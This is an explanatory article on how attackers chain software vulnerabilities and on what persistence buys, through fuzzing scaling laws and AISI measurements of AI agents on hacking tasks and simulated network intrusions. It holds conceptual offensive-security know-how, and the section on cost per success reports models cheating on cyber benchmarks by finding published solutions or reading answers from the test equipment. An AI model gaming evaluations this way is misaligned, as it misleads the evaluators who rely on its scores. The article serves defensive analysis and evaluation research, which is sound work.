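# Automated persistence and vulnerability chaining: effects on attackers, defenders and what to fix first

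## What a vulnerability chain is and why attackers need one

A vulnerability chain is a series of flaws in a computer system that an attacker uses one after another, each flaw supplying something the next one needs. A single flaw is now seldom enough to take full control of a phone, web browser or operating system, so attackers usually have to find several and combine them. Building a chain used to take scarce specialists weeks or months, and the expense kept most attackers out. Automated tools have made trying less expensive, as have AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run code, read the result and try again. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, warns that attackers increasingly use AI to find and exploit flaws. This raises the question of whether attackers with tools that can keep trying indefinitely can combine many small flaws into a serious break-in.

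### Flaws, exploits and patches

CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws. Its reference page *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. In other words, it is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. An office building has a similar weakness if its fire door fails to latch, or if the latch works but the caretaker props the door open, which is like a bad configuration.

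An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve an attacker's aim. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a flaw, but it need not give an attacker anything useful. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can be hard. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much of the internet relies on to process video. A specially made video file could crash the program, but they thought it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

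Suppose the fire door leads only to a stairwell, a notice in the stairwell says which office holds the keys, and any coin will turn the lock on the key cabinet. A surveyor who judged each alone would call it a minor weakness, meaning a vulnerability that by itself earns a low or moderate rating or does little harm. But an intruder who uses them in order can open the safe. A sequence like this is called a chain, and each weakness in it is a link.

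Real chains can contain links just as unimpressive. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes how a winning contestant called Pinkie Pie used six bugs to take over Google's Chrome browser. One of the last two let a confined part of the browser send an instruction that only the browser itself should send. The other was a missing confirmation prompt. A missing prompt seems minor by itself, but at the end of that chain it let the contestant's own code run with all of the user's privileges. Another contestant's chain used roughly ten bugs, according to Chromium Blog.

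A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so nobody is working on a fix. An N-day is public and has a patch, but remains on systems that have not installed it. Attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, just as thieves could learn about a faulty car door lock from a recall notice. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

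The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the affected systems. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder on 26 June 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2026). A fix reached Google's ChromeOS on 18 September but didn't reach its Pixel phones until 5 January 2026, 109 days later. The flaw was public for the last 82 of those days. The gap was longer still for owners who put off the update.

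During those 82 days the flaw fitted neither label comfortably. Dolby knew about it, so it was not a zero-day, but Pixel owners had no patch to install. Published counts classify such flaws differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of flaws used in real attacks, counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, even if the maintainers already knew about it.

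### Why one flaw is seldom enough

Attackers did not choose to make their work this complicated. Two protections in particular force it on them, address randomisation and sandboxes.

A computer's memory is like a very long row of numbered slots. Some of them hold the record of what each user may do, and an attacker who could overwrite that record would control the machine. If every machine used the same layout, the attacker could work out the record's slot number once and use it on all of them. Address randomisation moves the contents to unpredictable positions, so an attacker with a flaw that only overwrites memory can change a slot but does not know what is in it. A flaw that only reads memory shows where things are but cannot change them. Carlini and colleagues use this pair of flaws to explain why attackers of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls everything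 else) must chain vulnerabilities. The attacker uses the reading flaw to find the record and the overwriting flaw to change it because, they write, neither is of much use alone with all defences in place.

Google Project Zero built a two-link chain against the Pixel 9 and found that the kernel's address randomisation was ineffective because of a problem known since 2016. A basic version of the kernel exploit took three weeks. The team estimated that working randomisation would have added about six weeks, and said that in that case "we may not have pursued it". Some of the safety of ordinary devices has come from skilled people deciding that an attack was not worth another month and a half of work, and it is not clear that an automated attacker would make the same decision.

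A sandbox encloses a program that handles material from strangers, such as web pages or incoming messages, and gives it only the privileges it needs. An attacker who takes over an audio decoder inside a sandbox controls only the decoder and must find another flaw to reach the rest of the phone. Each extra barrier tends to require another link in the chain, and the Pixel chain was unusually short because it had few barriers to cross. The first link was the Dolby flaw, which an attacker could reach without any action by the user because the phone transcribes incoming audio messages automatically. The second was a flaw in a driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware, and it led straight to the kernel. Android's rating scheme at first put both flaws at Moderate. On the Pixel 9 the decoder ran without a restriction that several other Android phones applied, and Google Project Zero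 thought the restriction would have added at least a person-month to the team's work.

If protections force attackers to chain vulnerabilities, better protections should lead to longer chains, and there is some evidence of this in real attacks. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Fifteen were in mobile operating systems, up from nine the year before, and one reason they give is that several chains contained three or more flaws. These figures are a rough guide at best. Investigators also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, which raises the count even if attackers do nothing differently, and the mobile total was higher in 2023, at 17. Some attackers used only one or two flaws because they settled for less than the deep control that requires a chain, for example the contents of a single app.

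### Operation Triangulation

In 2023, the Moscow security company Kaspersky discovered the best-documented long chain built by people after noticing odd traffic on its own office Wi-Fi and tracing it to employees' iPhones. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) reconstructed the attack, which used four zero-days and worked on iOS versions up to 16.2.

The attack began with a message that the user never saw. The phone processed its attachment automatically, and a flaw in a font-handling feature from the early 1990s let the attackers run their first code. A flaw in the kernel then let that code read and write all of the phone's physical memory. Schneier, in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, notes that on most other platforms the attackers would have needed nothing more. Recent iPhones, however, have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of kernel memory even after attackers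 have compromised the kernel. The attackers bypassed it through a hardware feature of Apple's chips that no public document mentions.

These three flaws gave the attackers full control of the phone. (Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation*, a shorter summary, attributes full control to all four flaws, but in the technical account the fourth came afterwards.) They used that control to wipe the traces of the break-in and invisibly open Safari on a web page of their own. The page checked whether the phone belonged to one of their targets. If it did, they broke in a second time through a flaw in Safari, then used the same kernel flaw and hardware feature again before installing their spyware.

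The first exploit ran to about 11,000 lines of code, most of it for finding and changing data in memory, and worked on both old and new iPhones. The kernel exploit for the second pass was also very large and shared almost nothing with the first. Larin and colleagues, who had reported more than thirty zero-days used in real attacks, called the chain the most sophisticated they had ever seen.

Larin tried to work out how the attackers could have learned about the hidden hardware. He thought anyone could probably have found one part of what they knew by experiment. But Apple's own software never uses the feature that defeated the guard, he found no trace of it in any firmware he searched, and he did not see how experiment could have revealed it. He allowed that an early software release might have exposed it by mistake. This is one researcher's judgement about one link, made before AI agents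 could do this kind of work. Still, it suggests that while more attempts might replace much of the long, skilled labour in that chain, the hardware link may have required information that the attackers got from somewhere else.

Once a chain exists, its later users need much less skill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete iPhone chains and reuse two of the Triangulation flaws. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code and concluded that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both, and that the developers had kept extending the framework. The kit holds several exploits for each role, including five that break in through the browser, each for a different range of iOS versions, and five that bypass the hardware guard. If one exploit stops working, another with the same role can replace it. Google Threat Intelligence Group first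 saw the kit with a customer of a surveillance company, then with a suspected Russian espionage group, and finally with criminals in China who were after cryptocurrency. By then Apple had patched the flaws, and the kit worked only on phones that lacked the updates. It remains unclear how the kit passed from one group to the next.

### Chains inside a device and sequences across a network

Security writers also use "chain" to mean the series of steps intruders take through an organisation's network, which is a different thing. Intruders might enter through a device at the network's edge, such as the gateway for remote workers, then collect passwords, log in to one machine after another and copy the data they want. Many of these steps exploit no vulnerability. For example, the software permits logging in with a stolen password. "Network attack sequence" is a better name, and a long sequence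 may contain only one vulnerability or none.

A single vulnerability in an edge device or security appliance is often enough to get into an organisation's network. Charrier and colleagues report that just over half of the zero-day use they could attribute to state espionage groups in 2025 targeted these devices. Flaws in this equipment often give attackers reliable control without the delicate memory manipulation that phones and browsers require. The weeks needed to build a chain help protect phones, but they do little for an organisation whose gateway can be compromised through one flaw.

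The evidence differs as well. A software chain is a program, so another researcher can run it against the same version of the product to check whether it works and count the links. Investigators have to reconstruct a network intrusion from whatever the machines recorded. Most edge devices cannot run the monitoring software that organisations put on their other computers, so Charrier and colleagues suspect their count of 14 edge-device zero-days is too low.

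Persistence is also riskier for an attacker on a live network than in building a software chain. Someone building a chain can buy the phone, or copy the software, and fail in private as often as necessary. Carlini and colleagues ran their AI tests this way, on copies of the software in containers cut off from the internet. On a live network, somebody may notice each failed attempt, and the intruder cannot reset the network and start again. An AI agent's success at software chains therefore does not show that it can get through a guarded company network, or vice versa.

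### Where persistence could shift the balance

The offence–defence balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. Automated persistence could shift this balance at four stages: searching for flaws, building exploits from them, joining the exploits into a chain, and using the chain before defenders install the patches.

The Pixel work gives a human baseline for the early stages. Google Project Zero found the Dolby flaw in under two days and the driver flaw in under one. Before that, the team had spent about three weeks preparing to study the decoder and four weeks developing a tool for analysing drivers, much of which it can reuse. The two exploits then took about eleven weeks in total. For this team, at least, exploiting the flaws took much longer than finding them, so a machine that only found flaws faster would have saved little time.

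Suppose, for illustration, that a target requires three links and an attacker has a one in ten chance of obtaining a usable flaw for each. If the chances are independent, the attacker completes the chain one time in a thousand. If persistence triples the chance at each link, to three in ten, the chance of completing the chain rises 27-fold, to 27 in a thousand. This is the main reason to expect persistence to matter more against layered systems than results on single flaws would suggest. The same multiplication can help defenders, because a chain fails if they close every available flaw for any one link.

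However, real attackers do not start from nothing each time. Google Project Zero cites strong evidence that companies selling exploits already hold kernel flaws for most Android devices, so their customers need only one new way into a device to complete a chain. Cloudflare, which sells protection for websites, tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on its own code and saw the largest change in the model's ability to join bugs into a chain. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that earlier models found many of the same bugs but left the chain unfinished.

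At the last stage, the attacker has to finish before the defender patches the flaws. The Pixel exploits took eleven weeks, or 77 days, and the Dolby flaw was public and unpatched on Pixel phones for 82 days. The driver flaw had been public for even longer. An engineer with that team's skills who started the day the Dolby flaw became public could have had a basic version of the whole chain working five days before the patch.

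## What more fuzzing buys

Fuzzing automated the search for software flaws long before language models could do it. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) defines fuzzing as feeding a program random or deliberately malformed input to detect bugs. A fuzzer can run day and night unattended, so anyone who wants more searching can rent more computers. Researchers have measured how much more fuzzers find with those extra computers, which makes fuzzing a good first test of how much persistence helps.

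### How a fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers feed random data to a program and wait for a crash. This works badly on a video player, for example, because the player rejects almost every random file within its first few checks. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by recording which parts of the program each input reaches.

Somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's raw bytes to the functions under test. They usually also supply some valid sample files, and they build a version of the target that records its own path through the code. The most common fuzzers track jumps from one block of code to the next, as GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

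1. It picks a file from its collection and changes it at random.
2. It runs the program on the changed file and records the jumps.
3. If the program crashes, or a built-in checker detects an illegal use of memory, it saves the file for someone to examine.
4. If the program made a jump that no earlier file had caused, it adds the file to the collection. Otherwise it throws the file away.

The last step lets the fuzzer get past the player's checks one at a time. A file that passes one check becomes the starting point for thousands of variants, some of which pass the next. Similarly, a lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, forty tries are enough to open it.

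The video library FFmpeg was an early fuzzing target. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes two years of fuzzing it at Google, starting on 500 processor cores and growing to 2,000. The FFmpeg project made 1,120 fixes as a result. Each round typically produced fewer crashes than the one before, even though the hardware and methods kept improving.

Google has offered the same service free to open-source projects since 2016, under the name OSS-Fuzz. Within five months it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). The latest totals on the project's own page (Google, *OSS-Fuzz*), from May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs found and fixed across 1,000 projects. GitHub puts the number of projects at more than 1,300.

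When large-scale fuzzing was new, some people feared it would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. Carlini and colleagues write that it did, but that fuzzers are now a critical part of how defenders secure software. The way returns to fuzzing diminish may be part of the reason.

### The price of one more bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how adding machines affects what fuzzing finds. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on 294 open-source programs. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test suite in which every program contains a known vulnerability. The other six included FFmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark. Most runs lasted six hours, and one set lasted three months. Together, the runs used more than four years of processor time.

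The larger fleets of machines were hypothetical. Böhme and Falk ran each campaign once and rescaled the clock, so a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. Real machines do not, so finding extra bugs takes more machines than their figures suggest.

Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. One machine took five hours and 55 minutes to produce crashes in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. The method almost guarantees this result, because it rescales the clock to represent more machines.

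The result for new bugs is more informative, because it depends on how discoveries were spread over time in the real runs. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new finds, so a tester has to multiply the machines again for each additional bug found in the same time. In the test suite with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating finds to the number of doublings accounted for more than 97% of the variation. Some programs did worse than the line. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. Coverage of the XML library libxml2 suddenly picked up partway through, then settled on a second straight line.

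There is less evidence about vulnerabilities than four years of data might suggest. Böhme and Falk could count known vulnerabilities only in the 25-program suite. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, they counted campaigns that crashed. Most of the remaining measurements are of code reached, and a fuzzer has to reach code to find a bug there but can still miss it.

### Why the price doubles

A little probability explains both results. Suppose each random input has a chance *q* of triggering a particular bug. One input misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

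1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

While *n* is much smaller than 1/*q*, this is close to *n* × *q*, so doubling the inputs roughly doubles the chance. At *n* = 1/*q* the chance reaches about 63%, and after that it levels off towards 100%. So for any single bug, extra machines are good value until the fuzzer has probably found it. The exponential cost arises because some bugs are far rarer than others.

Suppose a night of fuzzing comes to a million inputs, and each bug in the program is half as likely to be hit as the one before. Some of the bugs in the list might look like this:

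| Bug | How often an input triggers it | Chance of finding it with 1 million inputs | Chance with 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 250,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| B | 1 in 500,000 | 86% | 98% |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 63% | 86% |
| D | 1 in 2 million | 39% | 63% |
| E | 1 in 4 million | 22% | 39% |
| F | 1 in 8 million | 12% | 22% |

Doubling the machines gives each bug the chance of being found that the next easier bug had before. The percentages in the column all move down one row, a near-certainty is added at the top, and the expected number of finds rises by about one. The next bug after that takes four million inputs, and the one after that takes eight million. Finding ten more bugs takes about a thousand times as many machines as at the start, and finding twenty more takes about a million times as many.

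Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs whose rarities ranged over a scale like this one and got nearly the same straight lines as in their experiments. The pattern would not appear if the program had only one bug left, or if all its bugs were equally hard to hit. They infer that real bugs vary in this way, with a few that almost any run will hit and a great many that almost no run will hit. Their derivation covers only fuzzers that draw inputs blindly. Only the experiments support the law for coverage-guided fuzzers, whose chances improve as the collection of files grows.

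### What a quiet run leaves behind

By this reasoning, a program that has stopped crashing may still have many bugs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimated what remains using a method from ecologists, who face the same problem when they count insects in a rainforest. They catch some species hundreds of times and others only once. If they have caught many species only once, there are probably many more they have not caught at all.

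In Böhme's version, each input is a captured insect, and its species is the behaviour the tester chooses to record, such as the input's path through the program. The standard estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. Suppose a fuzzer has run a billion inputs without a crash, and ten paths have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is one in 100 million. If any vulnerability would also show up as a new path, the chance that the next input exposes one is no higher than that.

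Böhme tested such estimates on six security-critical programs, fuzzing them with AFL for a total of 8.2 months. The error was reasonably small and shrank as runs grew longer, even though AFL does not meet the theory's assumption of random sampling.

A one in 100 million chance of finding a new path is still a risk because it applies to each input, and inputs take little compute. Another billion could reveal up to ten new paths, any of which might lead to a vulnerability. Under the formula for a single bug, a flaw that one input in a billion triggers has a 37% chance of going undetected after a billion inputs, and it takes three billion to reduce that to 5%.

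The estimate also covers only what this fuzzer can reach through this harness. If the harness never calls the faulty code, *q* is zero and the fuzzer can run for years without finding the bug. The media framework GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active fuzzers, which together reached about 19% of its code. OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 139 fuzzers.

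### An attacker with more machines

Böhme and Falk apply their law to an imaginary case in which Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding new bugs. Google rents a hundred times as many machines, 2.5 million, for a month, then finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase. The law predicts that the attacker will find at most five more bugs.

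They also give an attacker with only twice Google's enlarged fleet at most a 15% chance of finding a critical bug. That looks too low under their own law, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase in fleet size is about three-quarters of a bug per doubling, which would give the attacker a roughly even chance.

In the halving example, suppose the defender has run *n* inputs and fixed every flaw they exposed. If inputs are independent, it makes no difference who runs them, so the attacker's run extends the defender's. An attacker who runs *m* inputs can expect to find log₂(1 + *m*/*n*) flaws that the defender missed. An attacker who matches the defender's effort can expect to find one. Three times the effort yields two, seven times yields three, and a hundred times yields between six and seven. An attacker with a tenth of the defender's effort has about one chance in seven of finding anything.

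This favours defenders who started early, because an attacker has to match all the fuzzing they have run so far, not just tonight's. It does not make them safe, because a rich attacker who matches that total can expect to find about one flaw, and one may be enough for someone whose chain is missing a single link. The flaw also has to be useful to the attacker, though, and many crashes are not.

Repeating the defender's discoveries is much easier. With a hundred times the machines, an attacker could reproduce a month of them in about seven hours. A flaw that the defender has found but not yet fixed is therefore hard to keep secret, at least from anyone using a similar fuzzer. The defender gains a lasting advantage only when users install the patch.

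The calculation also leaves out changes to the program, and most programs keep changing. New code brings new bugs that are easy to find, and whoever fuzzes it first finds them. OSS-Fuzz has helped defenders do this. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that the service often caught bugs quickly and that developers often patched them quickly.

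### The flaw that fuzzers missed

All of this assumes that both sides use the same tool. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found is a good test of what happens when they don't. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. By then FFmpeg was, or was about to become, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. According to Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

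If the five million runs were independent and random, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only bugs that appear more often than about once in 1.7 million runs. But the inputs were probably not random in the way that mattered. The flaw appears only when one count in a video file goes far beyond anything in ordinary video. A file with a count halfway to that point may well send the program through the same jumps as a normal file, and the fuzzer would then discard it rather than build on it. GitHub describes a simpler case of the same weakness, in which a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without hitting the one value that would crash it.

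In a typical run, Carlini and colleagues explain, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check, so it doesn't have to find the right file by chance. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up other important vulnerabilities. These figures come from the developer, but the maintainers have backed up the central finding. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending real, working patches. A few months later, the security company depthfirst reported that its own AI agent had found 21 more FFmpeg flaws for about $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*.

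This is consistent with Böhme and Falk's law, which concerns running one tool for longer. They concluded that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the remedy is a smarter fuzzer. But defenders can take only limited comfort from the law. Years of fuzzing make the next bug hard to find for anyone who fuzzes in the same way, but a rival with a different method may find many easy bugs in the same program. That method will presumably reach diminishing returns too.

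The same thing happened before AI with the image libraries ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick. People had already fuzzed and audited both widely when the libraries joined OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. Fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours of each joining and went on to find more than 425, according to Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*. An older method can also find failures that a newer one misses. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), fuzzing ten utility programs exposed 24 distinct failures, of which a modern coverage-guided fuzzer caught 17 and plain random fuzzing caught the other seven.

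The best direct comparison of a fuzzer with an AI model comes from Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google regularly searches with both. Groß (2026) reports in *Fuzzers vs. AI* that over six months the AI system, BigSleep, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, found 37. A quarter of the finds overlapped, though a separate experiment put the potential overlap at roughly 60%. By either figure, each tool found flaws the other would have missed, and Groß recommends using both.

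### Harnesses written by AI

AI can also improve fuzzing itself, most directly by writing harnesses that reach new code. This used to take an expert. In *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four PhD students set up earlier harness-writing tools on new libraries, which took an average of between five and 12 hours per library, depending on the tool.

The first notable results came in late 2024, when Google (2024) reported 26 vulnerabilities found with harnesses that AI had written or improved. One was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. According to The Hacker News (2024), Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The flaw was minor, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10.

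FuzzAgent automates the whole job, from building the library to examining the crashes. Lyu and colleagues tried it on 20 widely used libraries. It needed no human help and cost an average of $3.17 per library in model fees. It reached 45% more branches (points where the code can go one way or another) than the harnesses in OSS-Fuzz and found 102 new bugs, 90 of which maintainers have acknowledged or fixed. The OSS-Fuzz harnesses found none in the same experiment, roughly as expected, since they have already had years of machine time.

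Other systems have produced similar but smaller gains. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) combined a language model with a fuzzer and reported 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered. Maintainers confirmed 26 of the vulnerabilities. Sometimes repairing an existing harness is enough. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes how fixing a broken harness exposed a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's maintainers have also adopted an AI-rewritten harness, which covers 2.64 times as many branches as the previous version.

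More coverage does not bring a proportional increase in bugs found. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new harness generator with an earlier one, PromeFuzz, on 25 projects. The new generator covered 4.26 times as many branches but detected only 1.36 times as many bugs. A new harness may also find bugs in code that an old one has already covered. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), AI-written harnesses that cost about $3.20 each found three new bugs, all in functions that OSS-Fuzz was already exercising.

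AI help doesn't always make fuzzing more effective. In the *AIJon* (2026) experiments, a model wrote hints into a program's source code about which values the fuzzer should focus on. The hints sped up the discovery of 16 bugs and slowed it down for 18. Hints from human experts did about as well, so the problem seems to be more with the use of hints than with the model.

Cheap harnesses also produce false alarms, because a harness that misuses a library can crash it without revealing a flaw. Of the 128 crashes that FuzzAgent classed as library bugs, 26 were mistakes. In the same trial, only one of PromeFuzz's 316 candidates was a real bug. Attackers face this problem too, since they could have harnesses written just as cheaply with the model Lyu and colleagues used, whose weights anyone can download. But an attacker can stop checking after the first useful flaw, while a defender has to check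 every candidate. Defenders also have candidates from sources other than harnesses to check. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning with its models produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

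## What longer runs buy for AI agents

When an input fails to crash a program, a fuzzer records little more than whether the input reached new code. An AI agent can learn more from a failure. Suppose an agent guesses that a backup server trusts every machine nearby, sends it a request and receives a refusal that mentions a missing certificate. The agent can use that detail to form and test a better guess. If each failure improves the next attempt, longer runs should help agents more than extra machines help fuzzers. The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It has found large gains from longer runs, mostly in models that were already good enough to use them.

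### What a token budget pays for

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that a language model can read and write in a run. At each step, the model rereads the record of the run so far, and all of that rereading counts toward the limit. With a record of 100,000 tokens, a limit of 50 million tokens allows at most 500 steps.

A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace the older part of the record with a summary whenever the full record passed 130,000 tokens. The agent can then continue until the budget runs out, though it loses any detail the summary leaves out.

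AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments in which AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, let models run well past the usual limits. Each used its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round of action and response. Earlier models had rarely gained from longer runs because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Models from November 2025 onwards made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit.

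The success rate AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. That increase is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 3.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, solving the next 8% would take a budget of 250 million tokens.

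The runs were inexpensive. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and a few hard ones came close to $100.

AISI warns that its samples were too small to establish the true success rates, but a later, larger comparison supports the trend. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task, and all ten were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. Longer runs don't help as much with every kind of work. On a demanding software engineering test, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 of a percentage point. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help where a model can keep searching, use tools and check its own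 results. Hacking allows all three, and an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

Some reported successes on hacking tests come from cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. When the models were not instructed against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their passes, for example by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test equipment. Excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Private tasks like AISI's have no published solutions to find, but keeping tasks private does not stop a model from reading the answer from the test equipment.

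### The same curve as fuzzing

AISI's curve has the same shape as Böhme and Falk's curve for fuzzers, and the explanation may be similar. Suppose roughly equal numbers of tasks need 10 to 20 million tokens, 20 to 40 million, and 40 to 80 million. Each doubling of the budget then adds about the same number of solved tasks, so the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget.

The two curves measure different things, though. The fuzzing curve counts previously unknown flaws in programs that might have had few left. The agent curve shows the success rate on AISI's tasks, all of which are known to have a solution. A real target may have no usable flaw within reach, in which case a larger budget would not help. The agent curve must also flatten eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

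A fuzzer can also discard billions of inputs at little cost, while an agent's failed run may cost $10. But the agent's attempts can build on one another, and its operator can replace the model with a better one. New models arrive every few months, and each tends to achieve more than the last in a run of the same length.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Unlike a success rate, this measures what an attacker spends for each success. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50, because the $100 total includes the eight failed attempts.

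AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The values between them in the table assume that the success rate rises exactly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. The table also assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget, which slightly overstates token use because a successful run can stop early.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
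|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 1.3% | 93 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 5 million | 12% | 41 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 57 million |
| 20 million | 23% | 87 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

With a very small budget, nearly every attempt stops before it gets anywhere, so the few successes are expensive. A slightly larger budget lets many attempts that were close succeed, which lowers the cost per success. After that, the cost per success rises, because each doubling of the budget doubles the cost but adds only about five percentage points to the success rate. AISI and Irregular saw the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. AISI explains that later tokens increasingly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake, followed a useless idea or met a problem it cannot solve.

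A little calculus gives the cheapest budget. If success begins at a budget *B*₀ and then rises with the logarithm, the cost per success is proportional to

*B* / ln(*B*/*B*₀)

This is smallest when ln(*B*/*B*₀) = 1, or when *B* is about 2.7 times *B*₀. In the example, success begins at just over 1 million tokens, so the best budget is just under 3 million. By this measure, an attacker with many targets should make short attempts. An attacker who wants one particular target may need the long run, because the average doesn't show which tasks short attempts can solve at all.

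### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Single tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether agents could carry out a whole intrusion, AISI built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. These resemble the network attack sequences described earlier more than a software chain on one device. The agent starts with access to the network and has to cross it by a route the designers built in.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a whole company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Cooling Tower has seven steps and targets an industrial control system.

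Better models and larger token budgets both helped agents complete more steps on The Last Ones. With 10 million tokens, eighteen months of model progress raised the average from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular expertise from the person running the agent. In AISI's later report, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than it had averaged with 10 million.

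Counting steps overstates how close the agents came to finishing. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert only six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

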